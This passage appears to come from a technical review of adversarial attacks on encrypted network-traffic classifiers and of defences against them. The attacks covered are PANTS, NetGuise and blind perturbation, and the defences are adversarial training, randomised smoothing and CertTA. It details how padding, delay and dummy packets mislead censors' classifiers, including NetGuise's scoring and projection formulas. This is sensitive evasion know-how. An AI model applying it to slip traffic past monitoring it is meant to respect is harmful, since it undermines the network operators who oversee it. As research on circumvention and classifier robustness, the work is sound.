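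These figures appear to come from the application task with the end-host perturber, which can delay, pad and insert packets, while the on-path perturber can only delay them. The models for this task were also among the least accurate before any perturbation. The median of 35.31% includes the weaker perturber and the other two tasks, so it is a better guide to how often the method works. An operator whose classifier resembles the one in the example should still take the higher figures seriously.

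Jin and Apostolaki also state in a blog post about the paper that research-grade classifiers are 70.33% vulnerable, but they do not explain which tests this figure summarises.

### Access, speed and unsatisfiable conditions

PANTS needs white-box access to the classifier, which an operator testing its own model has. For cases without that access, Jin and Apostolaki tested how well the adversarial flows transfer between their four models for the application task. Most transfer rates were above 50%, so someone with only a surrogate model might still often fool the classifier. But all four models were trained on the same dataset, as in Nasr and colleagues' transfer tests.

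Solving is also slow. PANTS generated about 1.7 samples per second on machines with two ten-core processors, and about 0.3 per second when the perturber was on the path and the target model used statistics. One sample for each of the roughly 1,400 test flows in the application task would take about 14 minutes at the faster rate and 80 minutes at the slower one. Amoeba was slower, at about 0.2 samples per second including training time. PANTS is fast enough for an occasional test, but it is unsuitable for live traffic because it needs the whole flow in advance.

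*NetGuise* raises a third objection, that the solver often finds the conditions unsatisfiable under realistic network jitter, but it gives no failure rate. When the conditions are unsatisfiable, PANTS drops the latest one and continues the search with another.

The experiments in *NetGuise* also give the objection little support. They include a black-box version of PANTS, which crafts flows against a surrogate and then tries them on four other classifiers. In the targeted test on 30-packet flows that was also used for the adapted Amoeba, this version succeeded in 66.8% of cases on video traffic, 61.6% on VPN traffic and 58.2% on mobile traffic, which has the most jitter. All of its flows were valid. Each took about 57 ms to generate, far less than in Jin and Apostolaki's tests, perhaps because the flows were so short.

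Poor transfer between models explains the lower result on mobile traffic better than solver failures do. Against a classifier with the same architecture as the surrogate, the success rate was 74.5% on mobile traffic, 74.1% on video and 70.8% on VPN traffic. If jitter often defeated the solver, the mobile result should have been lower there too. The drop came from the other three classifiers. The mobile success rate was lowest, at 49.2%, against a simple statistical model that uses short patterns of packet sizes and directions.

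## Misleading classifiers that decide on the first few packets

PANTS needs the whole flow before it starts and can spread its changes over hundreds of packets. A perturber can change far fewer packets when the classifier decides after the first few. *NetGuise*, by Binghui Wu, Dinil Mon Divakaran and Mohan Gurusamy, examines classifiers that decide within 30 packets. Its system, also called NetGuise, usually misled them when it knew all 30 packets in advance, but did much worse when it had to act on each packet as it arrived.

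### Why fast networks decide early

A large Internet provider carries millions of flows at once, and a classifier has to store data about each one until it decides. *FastFlow* (Babaria, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) explains that deciding early frees computing power for other flows and lets the provider act sooner, for example by giving video calls a low-delay path. Memory is also scarce. *SpliDT* (2025) reports that on one programmable switch chip, storing four values for each of 65,000 flows fills a stage of the processing pipeline. A censor also has reason to decide early, because anything that passes before the decision has already reached the user.

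Systems differ in how many packets they wait for. The system in *immUNITY* (2026) can recognise harmless traffic from a flow's third packet, the first to carry data. *XNET* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps the first 20 packets of some flows because these usually include the server's name and certificate. FastFlow adjusts the number of packets for each flow. During a week on a campus network, it needed an average of 8.37 packets and half a second to identify the type of application, with over 91% accuracy.

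Waiting for more packets doesn't always make a classifier more accurate. In tests for *NetGuise*, four classifiers were 84% to 91% accurate after 10 packets and 95% to 99% accurate after 30. With 50 to 100 packets, their accuracy rose by at most another 1.6 points, and for some it fell.

### What the perturber can still change

The opening packets of a connection are also the least flexible. *Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes* (Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues, 2024) points out that each message in a TLS handshake depends on the one before it. The client's first message is usually 200 to 550 bytes long, while the server's reply can be several thousand bytes. These sizes, directions and timings remain visible even when the handshake travels inside an encrypted tunnel.

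NetGuise has the same limits as the adapted Amoeba. It can only pad or delay packets, so their number and directions stay the same. By default, it may add up to 30% to the window's bytes and up to 50% to its duration.

The attack again targets one particular permitted application, because the censor might also block a different application that the classifier mistakes the traffic for. The targeted success rate is the right measure of how often traffic passes as the chosen application, but it can understate how often users get past the censor, since they also get through if the classifier picks another permitted application. The share of flows that pass therefore lies somewhere between the targeted and untargeted success rates.

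### Choosing a flow to imitate

NetGuise first looks through the perturber's own recordings of the target application for a reference, a window of traffic that padding and delay could approach. It draws a random set of candidates and scores each one:

score = 0.3 × C_size + 0.3 × C_time + 0.4 × C_dir

C_dir is the share of packets whose directions already match. It has the largest weight because the perturber cannot change directions. The size term is

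C_size = exp(−(R + max(A − B, 0)) / S)

where R is the number of bytes the perturber would have to remove, A the number it would have to add, B the padding budget and S the size of the source window. Every byte to remove lowers the score, but bytes to add lower it only once they exceed the budget. C_time applies the same formula to delays.

The table shows an invented four-packet source with a budget of 300 bytes, and candidates from two target applications.

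| | Packet sizes (bytes) | To add | To remove | C_size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 200, 300, 150, 350 | | | |
| Candidate from application A | 250, 400, 150, 500 | 300 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Candidate from application B | 100, 150, 150, 100 | 0 | 500 | 0.61 |

The perturber can match the first candidate's sizes exactly by adding 50, 100, 0 and 150 bytes. It cannot match the second candidate's with any budget, because three of the packets would have to shrink.

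Real applications show the same asymmetry. In the VPN dataset, the early packets of remote-access sessions average 218 bytes and those of video streaming 685, so padding can move remote access towards streaming but not the reverse. A 30% budget raises the remote-access average only to about 283 bytes, yet disguising these flows as streaming succeeded 85.8% of the time. Disguising internet calls as chat succeeded 78.5% of the time, although the gaps between packets are about ten times as long in chat as in calls and the budget lets them grow by only half. NetGuise cannot make the traffic match the target application on average, so it must be exploiting what the classifier responds to. The researchers also write that the disguised packet sizes closely follow those of streaming, which is hard to reconcile with the budget.

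The choice of reference still matters. Across four pairs of applications, average success was 82.4% with NetGuise's references and 68.9% with random ones from the same target application. References as similar to the source as NetGuise's, but chosen without considering which changes were possible, gave 76.2%, so similarity alone accounted for about half of the improvement over random references.

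### From the reference to padding and delay

A transformer encodes the size, direction and delay of each source and reference packet as a list of 64 numbers. Cross-attention then compares each source packet with every reference packet and adds a weighted mix of the reference's numbers to the source packet's own. Replacing this step with a single average of the reference lowered the success rate against one classifier from 79.5% to 66.5%.

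The network then produces two raw outputs for each packet, o_s for size and o_t for time. A projection step converts them into permitted changes:

added bytes = σ(o_s) × min(1,500 − s, remaining byte budget)

added delay = σ(o_t) × remaining delay budget

Here s is the packet's size, and σ is the logistic sigmoid, so σ(o_s) and σ(o_t) are fractions. For a 300-byte packet with 2,000 bytes left in the budget, a fraction of 0.1 adds 120 bytes and reduces the budget to 1,880. NetGuise doesn't need a solver because no packet shrinks, leaves early or exceeds the size limit, whatever the network outputs.

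The projection also has a useful gradient, so the perturber can train the whole system against a surrogate without ever querying the observer's classifier. Training adjusts the network until the surrogate assigns the projected flows to the target application.

### Knowing the whole window or only the packets so far

The researchers tested NetGuise in two ways. In the whole-window test, it received all 30 packets before choosing any changes. In the causal test, it received placeholders for the packets still to come and could not revise a change after making it.

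| | VPN dataset | Mobile dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Whole window: targeted success | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Whole window: untargeted success | 90.1% | 89.7% |
| Causal: targeted success | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Causal: untargeted success | 56.3% | 41.9% |

The whole-window figures are averages over four classifiers. On these datasets, random padding and delay within the same limits achieved targeted success in 3% to 4% of cases, so nearly all of the whole-window effect comes from optimisation.

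A perturber could not run the whole-window version on a live connection, even by holding packets back, because the server replies only after the client's first message arrives. Many of the later packets do not exist yet while the earlier ones are being held. The 82% success rate is an upper limit measured on recordings. The gap between the two tests is meant to show how much of that success depends on information a live perturber cannot have.

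*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) described the underlying trade-off for speech recognition. The longer an attacker waits, the more of the input it knows and the less it can still change. The paper's system added short bursts of noise to commands as they were spoken, and it succeeded up to 43.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a method that had the full recording. Missing information explained little of that gap. The real-time system was a network trained to imitate the slower method, and its timing errors were almost as large when it had received the whole command as when it had received only part of it.

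The NetGuise comparison is better controlled because both tests use the same network design and projection, but they still differ in other ways. The causal rates are averages over classifiers that decide after 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 packets, whereas the whole-window rates are for 30 packets. The gap remains large at 30 packets, where the causal rate was 7.1% on the mobile dataset and at most 37.9% on the VPN dataset.

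The blind perturbation by Nasr and colleagues never uses future packets, so it should do equally well in both tests. With 30 packets, it did so on the VPN dataset, at 18.5% and 18.6%, but on the mobile dataset it fell from 22.2% to 7.3%. Something besides the missing future packets must have made the causal mobile test harder, so the drop from 81.8% to 7.1% probably overstates the value of knowing those packets.

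The causal results may also be too high. The budgets are percentages of the window's total bytes and duration, and the scoring formula compares all 30 source packets with each candidate. A live perturber has neither the totals nor the later packets when it starts, and the researchers do not explain what the causal version uses instead.

### Why the datasets differ

The whole-window rates are almost identical, so mobile flows are no harder to disguise when the perturber knows the whole window in advance. A causal perturber has to predict the rest of the flow, and the researchers attribute its poor result on mobile traffic to how much early packet sequences vary on cellular networks.

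The VPN dataset is probably easier to predict. Jorgensen, Holodnak and colleagues (2022), in *Extensible Machine Learning for Encrypted Network Traffic Application Labeling via Uncertainty Quantification*, recorded it on a testbed with ten applications in five categories. Scripts picked remote commands from a list of 17 and files to transfer from a list of 15, and bots replayed old chat logs. *NetGuise* treats one category as similar to censored proxy traffic, but that category consists of ordinary remote access, so the results on it provide little information about real circumvention tools.

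The number of classes also affects how often misclassified flows land in the target class. The VPN dataset has 5 classes and the mobile dataset about 12, so a misclassified mobile flow has many more wrong classes to land in besides the target. If the misclassified flows in the causal test had spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 14% of the VPN flows and 4% of the mobile flows would have landed in the target class. NetGuise reached 33.2% on VPN flows, 2.4 times the even-spread rate, and 5.6% on mobile flows, 1.5 times that rate. It did steer VPN flows better, but by less than the raw percentages suggest.

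### Overhead, speed and the relay

The causal version added 3.02% to the data on the VPN dataset but lengthened the window by 49.9%, almost the entire delay budget. On the mobile dataset, it added 13.5% to the data and 44.4% to the duration. The projection makes it easy to use up the delay budget early. If each packet takes half of what remains, ten packets use 99.9% of it.

The causal version of NetGuise reportedly takes 1.16 ms per flow on a graphics card. This is surprisingly fast, because it needs a new pass for every packet, and one pass over a complete window took 1.13 ms. Thirty separate passes would take about 34 ms. The reported time may come from processing many steps together, which a live system could not do. At about 1 ms per packet, NetGuise would be slower than Amoeba's policy, which was already too slow for most live packets.

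Like BLANKET, NetGuise needs a cooperating relay to alter the incoming packets, and its relay sits beyond the observer. A censor that discovers the relay's address can block it without classifying any traffic. NetGuise also leaves the contents of the TLS handshake unchanged, so a censor could notice that the handshake and the packet pattern match different applications. The experiments do not cover either kind of detection.

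The researchers replayed 200 altered flows through a software network to check whether they survive a real network stack. The success rate was 80.1%, compared with 3.2% for unaltered flows. The changes for the whole window were prepared in advance, so the replay did not test whether the two ends could coordinate their changes during a live connection.

### Unfamiliar networks and repeated retraining

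All the remaining tests use the whole-window version, so a live perturber should expect lower rates.

In one test, the observer trained its classifier on mobile traffic, but the perturber had no mobile traffic to train on. NetGuise reached 48.5% targeted success on mobile flows after training on video streams and 42.1% after training on the VPN dataset. The researchers do not explain where NetGuise found references for mobile applications that were missing from its training data. Even within the VPN dataset, success fell from 93.9% against the surrogate itself to 79.5% against a classifier with the same architecture but different training data.

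NetGuise held up better than Amoeba when the perturber and the observer both retrained for four rounds on the VPN dataset. In each round, the perturber first trained a new generator. The observer then trained a new classifier on the original recordings and an equal number of flows from that generator, labelled with their true applications. The table gives the targeted success rate at the start and after each retraining of the classifier.

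| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetGuise | 82.4% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 46.8% | 43.5% |
| PANTS, black-box version | 61.5% | 32.8% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 17.8% |
| Amoeba, adapted | 60.1% | 28.5% | 20.8% | 17.2% | 15.8% |

The observer gained 19.6 points on NetGuise in the first round and less in each later round, down to 3.3 points in the last. After four rounds, 55.5% of NetGuise's flows were still misclassified.

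An observer could probably do better than this. The classifier trained only on disguised flows from the latest round, so it could become worse at detecting earlier disguises. The perturber also had representative outputs from the previous round to learn from, which a real censor might not reveal. The researchers suggest that further retraining would make the censor block more legitimate traffic, but they do not report how accurate the retrained classifiers were on unaltered flows.

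### What helped the observer

Watching more packets and ignoring features that the perturber controls both helped the observer more than four rounds of retraining did.

| Classifier input | Macro-F1 on unaltered traffic | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 packets, all features | 97.2% | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| 50 packets, all features | 98.8% | 43.6% | 68.7% |
| 100 packets, all features | 97.7% | 26.1% | 46.4% |
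| 30 packets, without sizes | 62.1% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| 30 packets, directions only | 41.5% | 2.7% | 7.4% |

Basing the decision on 100 packets cut targeted success by more than two thirds without making the classifier less accurate, but it delays the decision and uses more memory for every flow. However, NetGuise changed only the first 30 packets in these tests. A perturber who expected a longer window could keep altering packets, and the experiments do not show how well that would work.

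NetGuise never changes a packet's direction, so a classifier that used only packet directions received the same input before and after perturbation. The remaining 2.7% must be its ordinary mistakes. But with a macro-F1 of 41.5%, such a classifier would be of little use for telling these applications apart.

Packet directions may be enough for the narrower task of detecting TLS handshakes inside encrypted tunnels. These handshakes reveal that a connection is using a proxy. Xue and colleagues looked for them and found that a censor could cope with heavy padding by relying on packet order and direction instead of size.

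A longer observation time can also make up for the loss of packet sizes. Jorgensen and colleagues tested their own classifier, which used windows of about 41 seconds, on the VPN dataset with every packet padded to the same size. Its F1 score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97. That score counts every window equally, so the common classes dominate it, and it is not directly comparable with the macro-F1 of 62.1% in the table. An observer who can wait that long may be able to classify traffic almost as accurately without packet sizes, in which case padding would give almost no protection.

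## Training and certifying classifiers against perturbed traffic

Waiting for more packets or ignoring packet sizes makes classification slower or less accurate. The alternative is to keep the same input and make the classifier harder to mislead. Adversarial training does this by adding perturbed flows to the training data. It usually helps against perturbations like those in the training data but does not guarantee robustness to others. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated bound changes the classifier's output, but the bound is often much smaller than the changes a perturber can make to real packets.

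### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss J small, on average, over the recorded flows. Adversarial training replaces each flow's loss with the largest loss a perturber could cause:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a flow, y its true label and S the set of perturbations δ that the perturber may use. The perturber solves the inner maximisation and the observer solves the outer minimisation. Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a large neural network, so the usual method approximates the solution with several steps of the gradient sign method and then updates θ on the resulting samples.

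For images, S normally contains every change of at most ε to each pixel. This definition does not suit traffic, because many small changes to its features cannot be produced in real flows. Jin and Apostolaki warn that training on flows no perturber could send wastes effort and can make the classifier less accurate on ordinary traffic. Training on a voice call delayed until it is unusable also makes calls harder to distinguish from other traffic. The method does not work for models without a useful gradient, such as random forests.

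### The 2021 tests

Nasr and colleagues tried three defences from image recognition against their own blind perturbations, then designed a fourth.

The first defence, a version of standard adversarial training, flipped the directions of randomly chosen packets in the training traces. This is a weak substitute for the original method because random flips do not maximise the loss and a perturber cannot reverse a packet's direction. The second, gradient regularisation, trains the classifier to have smoother gradients, so that small changes to the input should affect the output less. The third leaves the classifier unchanged, makes copies of each trace with 125 random directions flipped, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions on them.

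The tailored defence trains on the blind perturbations themselves. After a pass over the training data, the observer crafts perturbations against the current classifier, for all choices of source and target site, and adds the perturbed flows to the data. (The printed pseudo-code adds them only after the last pass, when it is too late to train on them, but the text describes the procedure correctly.)

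The table shows Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy on perturbed traffic. On unaltered traffic, the ordinary model's accuracy was 92%.

| Dummies inserted | No defence | Standard adversarial training | Gradient regularisation | Vote over noisy copies | Tailored training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 84% | 62% | 54% | 84% |
| 100 | 28% | 48% | 23% | 23% | 60% |
| 500 | 8% | 19% | 2% | 7% | 24% |

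Tailored training recovered three quarters of the lost accuracy with 20 dummies, half with 100 and about a fifth with 500. Random flips recovered as much with 20 dummies. The other two defences mostly reduced accuracy further.

The results for DeepCorr follow the same pattern. This table gives its true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, for delays with a mean of 0. Without perturbation, the true positive rate was 79%.

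| σ of the delays | No defence | Standard adversarial training | Gradient regularisation | Vote over noisy copies | Tailored training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 63% | 70% | 62% | 63% | 74% |
| 50 ms | 21% | 25% | 23% | 22% | 32% |
| 100 ms | 13% | 18% | 13% | 14% | 23% |

Tailored training recovered 10 or 11 points at every strength. This was most of the points lost at 10 ms but less than a fifth of those lost at 50 ms and above.

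Nasr and colleagues don't report how the hardened models performed on unaltered traffic, so we don't know how much accuracy they lost there, if any. Tailored training took orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training, which is unsurprising because 95 sites give 8,930 pairs of source and target.

The 24% accuracy with 500 dummies is hard to reconcile with the later retest by Mathews and colleagues, whose retrained classifier identified 89.6% of visits disguised by blind perturbations. The order in which the perturbations and classifier were updated may explain the difference. Nasr and colleagues may have crafted new perturbations against each hardened classifier, whereas Mathews and colleagues trained their classifier last, on traffic from the defence in use. The classifier in the Nasr study also had to handle every target at once.

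### Training on flows that a perturber could send

PANTS, the system that uses a constraint solver to find perturbed flows, also retrains classifiers on them. Standard adversarial training replaces the original samples with perturbed ones at every step, starting when the classifier has learned almost nothing. Jin and Apostolaki instead train the classifier fully, generate flows that mislead it, and then train it further on both these and the original flows. The method also works for random forests.

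PANTS produced between 1.16 and 180 samples for each original flow, depending on the task, the model and the perturber. The training data also includes perturbed flows that failed to mislead the classifier. These tend to lie closer to the decision boundary than the originals, so they help place the boundary more precisely.

Jin and Apostolaki report that this training made classifiers 52.7% more robust. If that means the attack success rate fell by 52.7%, a classifier that had been misled by 35.31% of flows, the median in their tests, would then be misled by about 16.7%. Training on PANTS's flows improved robustness 142% more than training on Amoeba's. Jin and Apostolaki suggest that Amoeba keeps exploiting one weakness, so the classifier learns less from its flows.

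The PANTS paper also evaluates NetShare, which generates synthetic traffic resembling the original recordings. NetShare was 92% less effective than PANTS at hardening the random forest and the convolutional network, 99% less effective for the transformer, and did not help the multilayer perceptron. More data alone therefore explains little of the improvement from PANTS.

The table gives the range of accuracy on unaltered traffic across the models for each task.

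| Task | Before | After training with PANTS |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting VPN traffic | 89.0–94.0% | 86.0–93.8% |
| Identifying a mobile application | 76.7–82.1% | 74.0–81.4% |
| Inferring video resolution | 78.2–82.2% | 79.0–81.7% |

Jin and Apostolaki's conclusion that accuracy did not drop is roughly right, but the lower ends of the ranges show that at least one VPN classifier lost 3 points or more and at least one application classifier lost 2.7 points or more. An operator would need to check the particular model.

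The improvement extended to perturbers that training had not assumed, including some strictly more capable than the one PANTS had simulated. This matters because an operator rarely knows who will alter the traffic or from where. A plausible reason is that many perturbations exploit the same coincidences in the training data, so a classifier that stops relying on one of them resists anyone who would have exploited it.

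The application task has about 5,700 training flows, so generating one round of samples at 1.7 per second would take a little over an hour with 1.16 samples per flow and a week with 180. *Adversarial Robustness of Traffic Classification under Resource Constraints* (2025) reports that compact models can also reach strong robustness, and that their vulnerability depends on how their input is structured.

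Retraining has no natural end, however, because the perturber can retrain too, as in the *NetGuise* tests.

### A guarantee from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one whose answers come with a guarantee. To classify a flow, the observer makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise to each and runs the classifier on all of them. The class with the most votes is the answer. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no perturbation shorter than a certain radius can change that answer:

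radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The formula applies only if p is above one half. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes.

The guarantee holds because a short perturbation barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies. At worst, a perturbation of length d lowers the winning share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

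Suppose an observer smooths a website classifier that reads 100 inter-packet delays, using noise of 20 ms. For one flow, the classifier assigns 90% of the noisy copies to the correct site and 10% to another. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the certified radius is 20 × 1.28 = 25.6 ms. A perturbation of length 10 ms could reduce the correct site's share to 78% at worst, and one of 25.6 ms could reduce it to 50%.

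A perturber can stay within this radius in several ways:

- change one delay by 25.6 ms
- change four delays by 12.8 ms each
- change all 100 delays by 2.56 ms each
- hold a single packet for 18 ms, which lengthens one delay and shortens the next.

None of these would change the classifier's answer, but the blind perturbations used against DeepCorr were far larger. Changes with a standard deviation of 20 ms across 300 delays have an L2 norm of about 346 ms, more than 13 times the certified radius. Even if 99.9% of the votes agreed, the radius would be only 62 ms.

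The noise added to the copies has a length of about 200 ms across 100 delays, much longer than the radius. A classifier can tolerate that much random noise because most of it points in harmless directions. The radius is smaller because the guarantee has to hold even for a perturbation that points entirely in the most harmful direction.

The observer also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, and must use a lower confidence bound on p for the guarantee to be valid. If 180 of 200 copies agree, the observer can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 0.82, which cuts the radius from 25.6 ms to about 18 ms. If all 200 agree, the bound is 0.966 and the radius is 36.5 ms. If the bound is one half or less, the smoothed classifier abstains.

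### Fitting the noise to uneven features

Adding the same amount of noise to every feature makes sense for pixels but not for traffic, because inter-packet delays and packet sizes have different units and follow different distributions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *BARS* that ordinary smoothing still gives every feature the same radius.

Suppose a classifier is sensitive to small changes in mean delay but hardly notices changes in mean size. Noise of 10 ms and 10 bytes might give a 90% vote, and so a radius of 12.8 in each unit. If noise of 10 ms and 100 bytes gives the same vote, the guarantee still covers 12.8 ms of delay but now covers 128 bytes of size. (A perturber who changes both features at once has to share the allowance between them.)

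BARS finds such noise automatically. Wang and colleagues' "distribution transformer" converts standard noise into noise with a different distribution for each feature. One search adjusts how much noise each feature gets relative to the others, and a second adjusts the overall scale. Both are meant to extend the noise to the classifier's decision boundary, where the radius can't get any larger.

Wang and colleagues tested BARS on three systems: Kitsune, which detects intrusions by learning what harmless traffic looks like; CADE, which recognises kinds of traffic absent from its training data; and ACID, which sorts malicious traffic into known classes. For all three, they report larger guaranteed regions than earlier methods gave. The average delay was also 99% shorter than with methods that check every possible input.

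They measure a region's size by averaging the radius over all features, but a large radius in a feature that the perturber cannot change raises the average without adding any protection.

### Noise only in features the intruder controls

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, adds noise only to features that a remote intruder can set directly, such as port numbers and the sizes of outgoing packets. The classifiers, LLaMA3 and Qwen3, are language models with 8 billion parameters each that receive a flow's statistics as text. Depending on the dataset, the intruder controls 14 of 25 features, 25 of 82 or 27 of 83.

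The reason for adding noise only to features an attacker can control is that noise in the others makes the vote less decisive and protects only against changes an attacker can't make. LLaMA3 abstained on 68% of flows in the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset with noise in every feature, compared with 8% when only the controllable features had noise.

Li's results show that training matters more than the choice of features. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of flows that the model both classified correctly and certified to a radius of 0.05. The radius has no unit because Li rescales the features, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the same scale. "Controllable" and "all" describe which features received noise in both training and testing. The number of copies is how many noisy versions of each flow Li added to the training data.

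| Dataset and model | No noise in training | Controllable, 2 copies | All, 2 copies | Controllable, 4 copies | All, 4 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 20.6% | 76% | 57% | 61% | 45% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 14.4% | 68% | 64% | 74% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 33.3% | 82% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 56.7% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | | 4% | 67% | 76% | 58% |
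| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | | 10% | 60% | 69% | 52% |

Smoothing was nearly useless in most cases when the models were trained without noise, because their answers changed whenever the numbers in the text changed slightly. This may also be why voting over noisy copies failed for Nasr and colleagues, who applied it to a classifier trained on clean traces.

Li's largest reported advantage, 72 points, is the gap between 76% and the 4% that the same model scored when tested with noise in all features. That model had trained with noise in the controllable features only, so the comparison favored that kind of noise. When each model trained on the same kind of noise used to test it, the advantage on CIC-IDS-2018 was 4 to 19 points. On HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 did better with noise in all features.

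On RT-IoT2022, the method failed with two noisy copies and worked with four, but four copies made LLaMA3 worse on CIC-IDS-2018. An observer would have to tune the number of copies for each dataset.

In another test, Li took the models trained on noise in all features and certified them on randomly chosen sets of features, each the same size as the controllable set. Their average certified accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for the controllable features, which shows that controllable features are not especially easy to certify. A guarantee for random features would be worthless in practice because the intruder could change features outside the set.

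A radius limits the combined change across features, but Li's intruder may change each controllable feature by up to a fixed amount ε. Covering all such changes to k features takes a radius of ε × √k, which for ε = 0.05 is 0.187 with 14 features and 0.26 with 27. The models reached this larger radius on 55% to 100% of flows in the first two datasets, and on about 65% in RT-IoT2022 with four copies.

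Li's threat model also includes limits of 0.15 and 0.30. With 200 copies and noise of 0.25, the method can certify a radius of at most 0.46, but ε = 0.15 requires at least 0.56, so it cannot certify any flow against either limit. More noise raises the maximum radius but makes the copies harder to classify.

The guarantee also excludes some of the easiest changes. A TCP flag is a single bit that marks an event such as the start or end of a connection, and switching it from 0 to 1 is a change of length 1. Li argues that the certificate is conservative for flags because no perturbation within the certified radius can flip one. But an intruder can flip a flag by setting the bit, and at this noise level the certificate does not cover that change.

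Smoothing a language model is also slow. Each flow needs 220 runs of the model, and Li's timings work out to very roughly ten seconds per flow at each noise level. By comparison, FastFlow identified applications within about half a second of a flow's start.

### From features to packets

Jin and Apostolaki object that certificates like BARS guarantee robustness only to limited changes in features, whereas a perturber changes packets. A small change to the packets can cause a large change in the features. In their example, inserting a dummy packet into a short gap can easily push a flow outside the guaranteed region.

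In the four-packet flow used earlier to illustrate insertion, the dummy packet at 12 ms changed the three delays the classifier reads from 10, 5 and 40 ms to 10, 2 and 3 ms. The changes are 0, −3 and −37 ms, with a combined length of 37 ms. One small packet therefore exceeds the 25.6 ms radius of the earlier example without delaying any of the original packets.

The objection applies to Li's method too. An extra outgoing packet raises the outgoing packet count, which the certificate covers, but it also changes the flow's overall packet rate. Li classes such rates as only indirectly controllable, and the certificate assumes they stay the same.

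*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by generating noisy copies that reflect the changes a perturber can actually make. These include changes of amount, such as padding and delay, and discrete changes, such as inserting dummy packets. CertTA derives a single guaranteed region for the combination. The paper appeared at the same conference as PANTS, so neither is a reply to the other.

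Gaussian noise cannot provide a guarantee against insertion, but random deletion can. This is the principle behind RS-Del, one of the methods with which Yan and colleagues compared CertTA. Suppose the observer deletes each packet from each copy with a probability of 90%. If the perturber has inserted k dummies, a copy loses all of them with a probability of 0.9ᵏ, and it is then indistinguishable from a copy of the original flow. The correct class therefore keeps at least

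0.9ᵏ × p

of the votes. With p = 0.9, this is 53% for five dummies and 48% for six, so the guarantee covers five dummies anywhere in the flow. The price is that the classifier has to work from a tenth of the packets.

Yan and colleagues tested CertTA on two datasets and six classifiers that take flow statistics, packet sequences or raw bytes as input: kFP, Kitsune, Whisper, DFNet, YaTC and TrafficFormer. They perturbed the traffic with BLANKET, Amoeba and a third method, Prism. They report much stronger guarantees than those from ordinary smoothing, BARS or RS-Del, with very little loss of accuracy on unaltered traffic. A certificate can therefore describe changes to packets, which answers the objection about features.

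### Certified accuracy and tested accuracy

Jin and Apostolaki also argue that certified robustness cannot match the robustness that adversarial training achieves in tests, and that tests better indicate the real risk. In Li's test on CIC-IDS-2018, the smoothed Qwen3 classifier resisted 91.4% of perturbations crafted on a surrogate model, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was 67.5%. Part of the gap arises because the test counted only flows that the model had classified correctly before perturbation.

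A test measures how a classifier performs against the perturbations someone tried, so its result is an upper limit that a better perturber can lower. A certificate gives a minimum that holds against any perturbation within its bound. In 2021, a classifier with tailored training scored 84% against 20 dummy packets, but only 24% when the perturber used the same method with more packets.

The size of the bound is a harder problem for certificates. Jin and Apostolaki's 20% limit on added delay allows a perturber to add two seconds to a ten-second flow. A certificate with a radius of a few tens of milliseconds guarantees almost nothing against that perturber. Adversarial training can at least prepare a classifier for delays that long. Yan and colleagues compared CertTA only with other certification methods, so their experiments don't show whether certification or adversarial training works better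 against the same perturber.

Yan and colleagues make a limited guarantee more useful by pairing the certified classifier with a detector for unusual traffic. A small perturbation falls within the guaranteed region and fails to change the classification, while a larger one may fall outside that region but is more likely to look abnormal. They report that the combination defended consistently well against both weak and strong perturbations. This defense depends on the detector noticing every perturbation too large for the certificate to cover, which would be hardest for delays that Nasr and colleagues' generator had shaped to resemble ordinary jitter.

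## Why reported success rates differ between studies

Blind adversarial perturbation reached a 91.8% success rate in its original untargeted test against Deep Fingerprinting, which used 500 dummy packets. Three later papers used the method as a baseline and reported success rates ranging from 4.1% to 93.9%. The papers computed the perturbation in much the same way but ran very different tests.

### One method in four papers

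| | Nasr and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Jin and Apostolaki | *NetGuise*, causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 91.8% | 62.6% to 93.9% | 10.31% (median) | 15.48% on VPN traffic, 4.11% on mobile traffic |
| Goal | Any wrong class | Pass as ordinary traffic | Any wrong class | One chosen class |
| Number of classes | 95 | 2 | 2, 11 or 18 | 5 or 12 |
| Permitted changes | 500 dummy packets | Padding, delay and dummy packets | Delay; from an end host, also padding and up to 20 dummies | Padding and delay |
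| Flow length | Up to 5,000 packets | Under 60 packets for 90.5% of Tor flows | Up to 400 packets for the models attacked | 5 to 30 packets |
| Access to the classifier | White-box | White-box | White-box | Surrogate only |
| Misclassified flows that count | All | All | Only those within the perturber's limits | Only valid ones in the chosen class |

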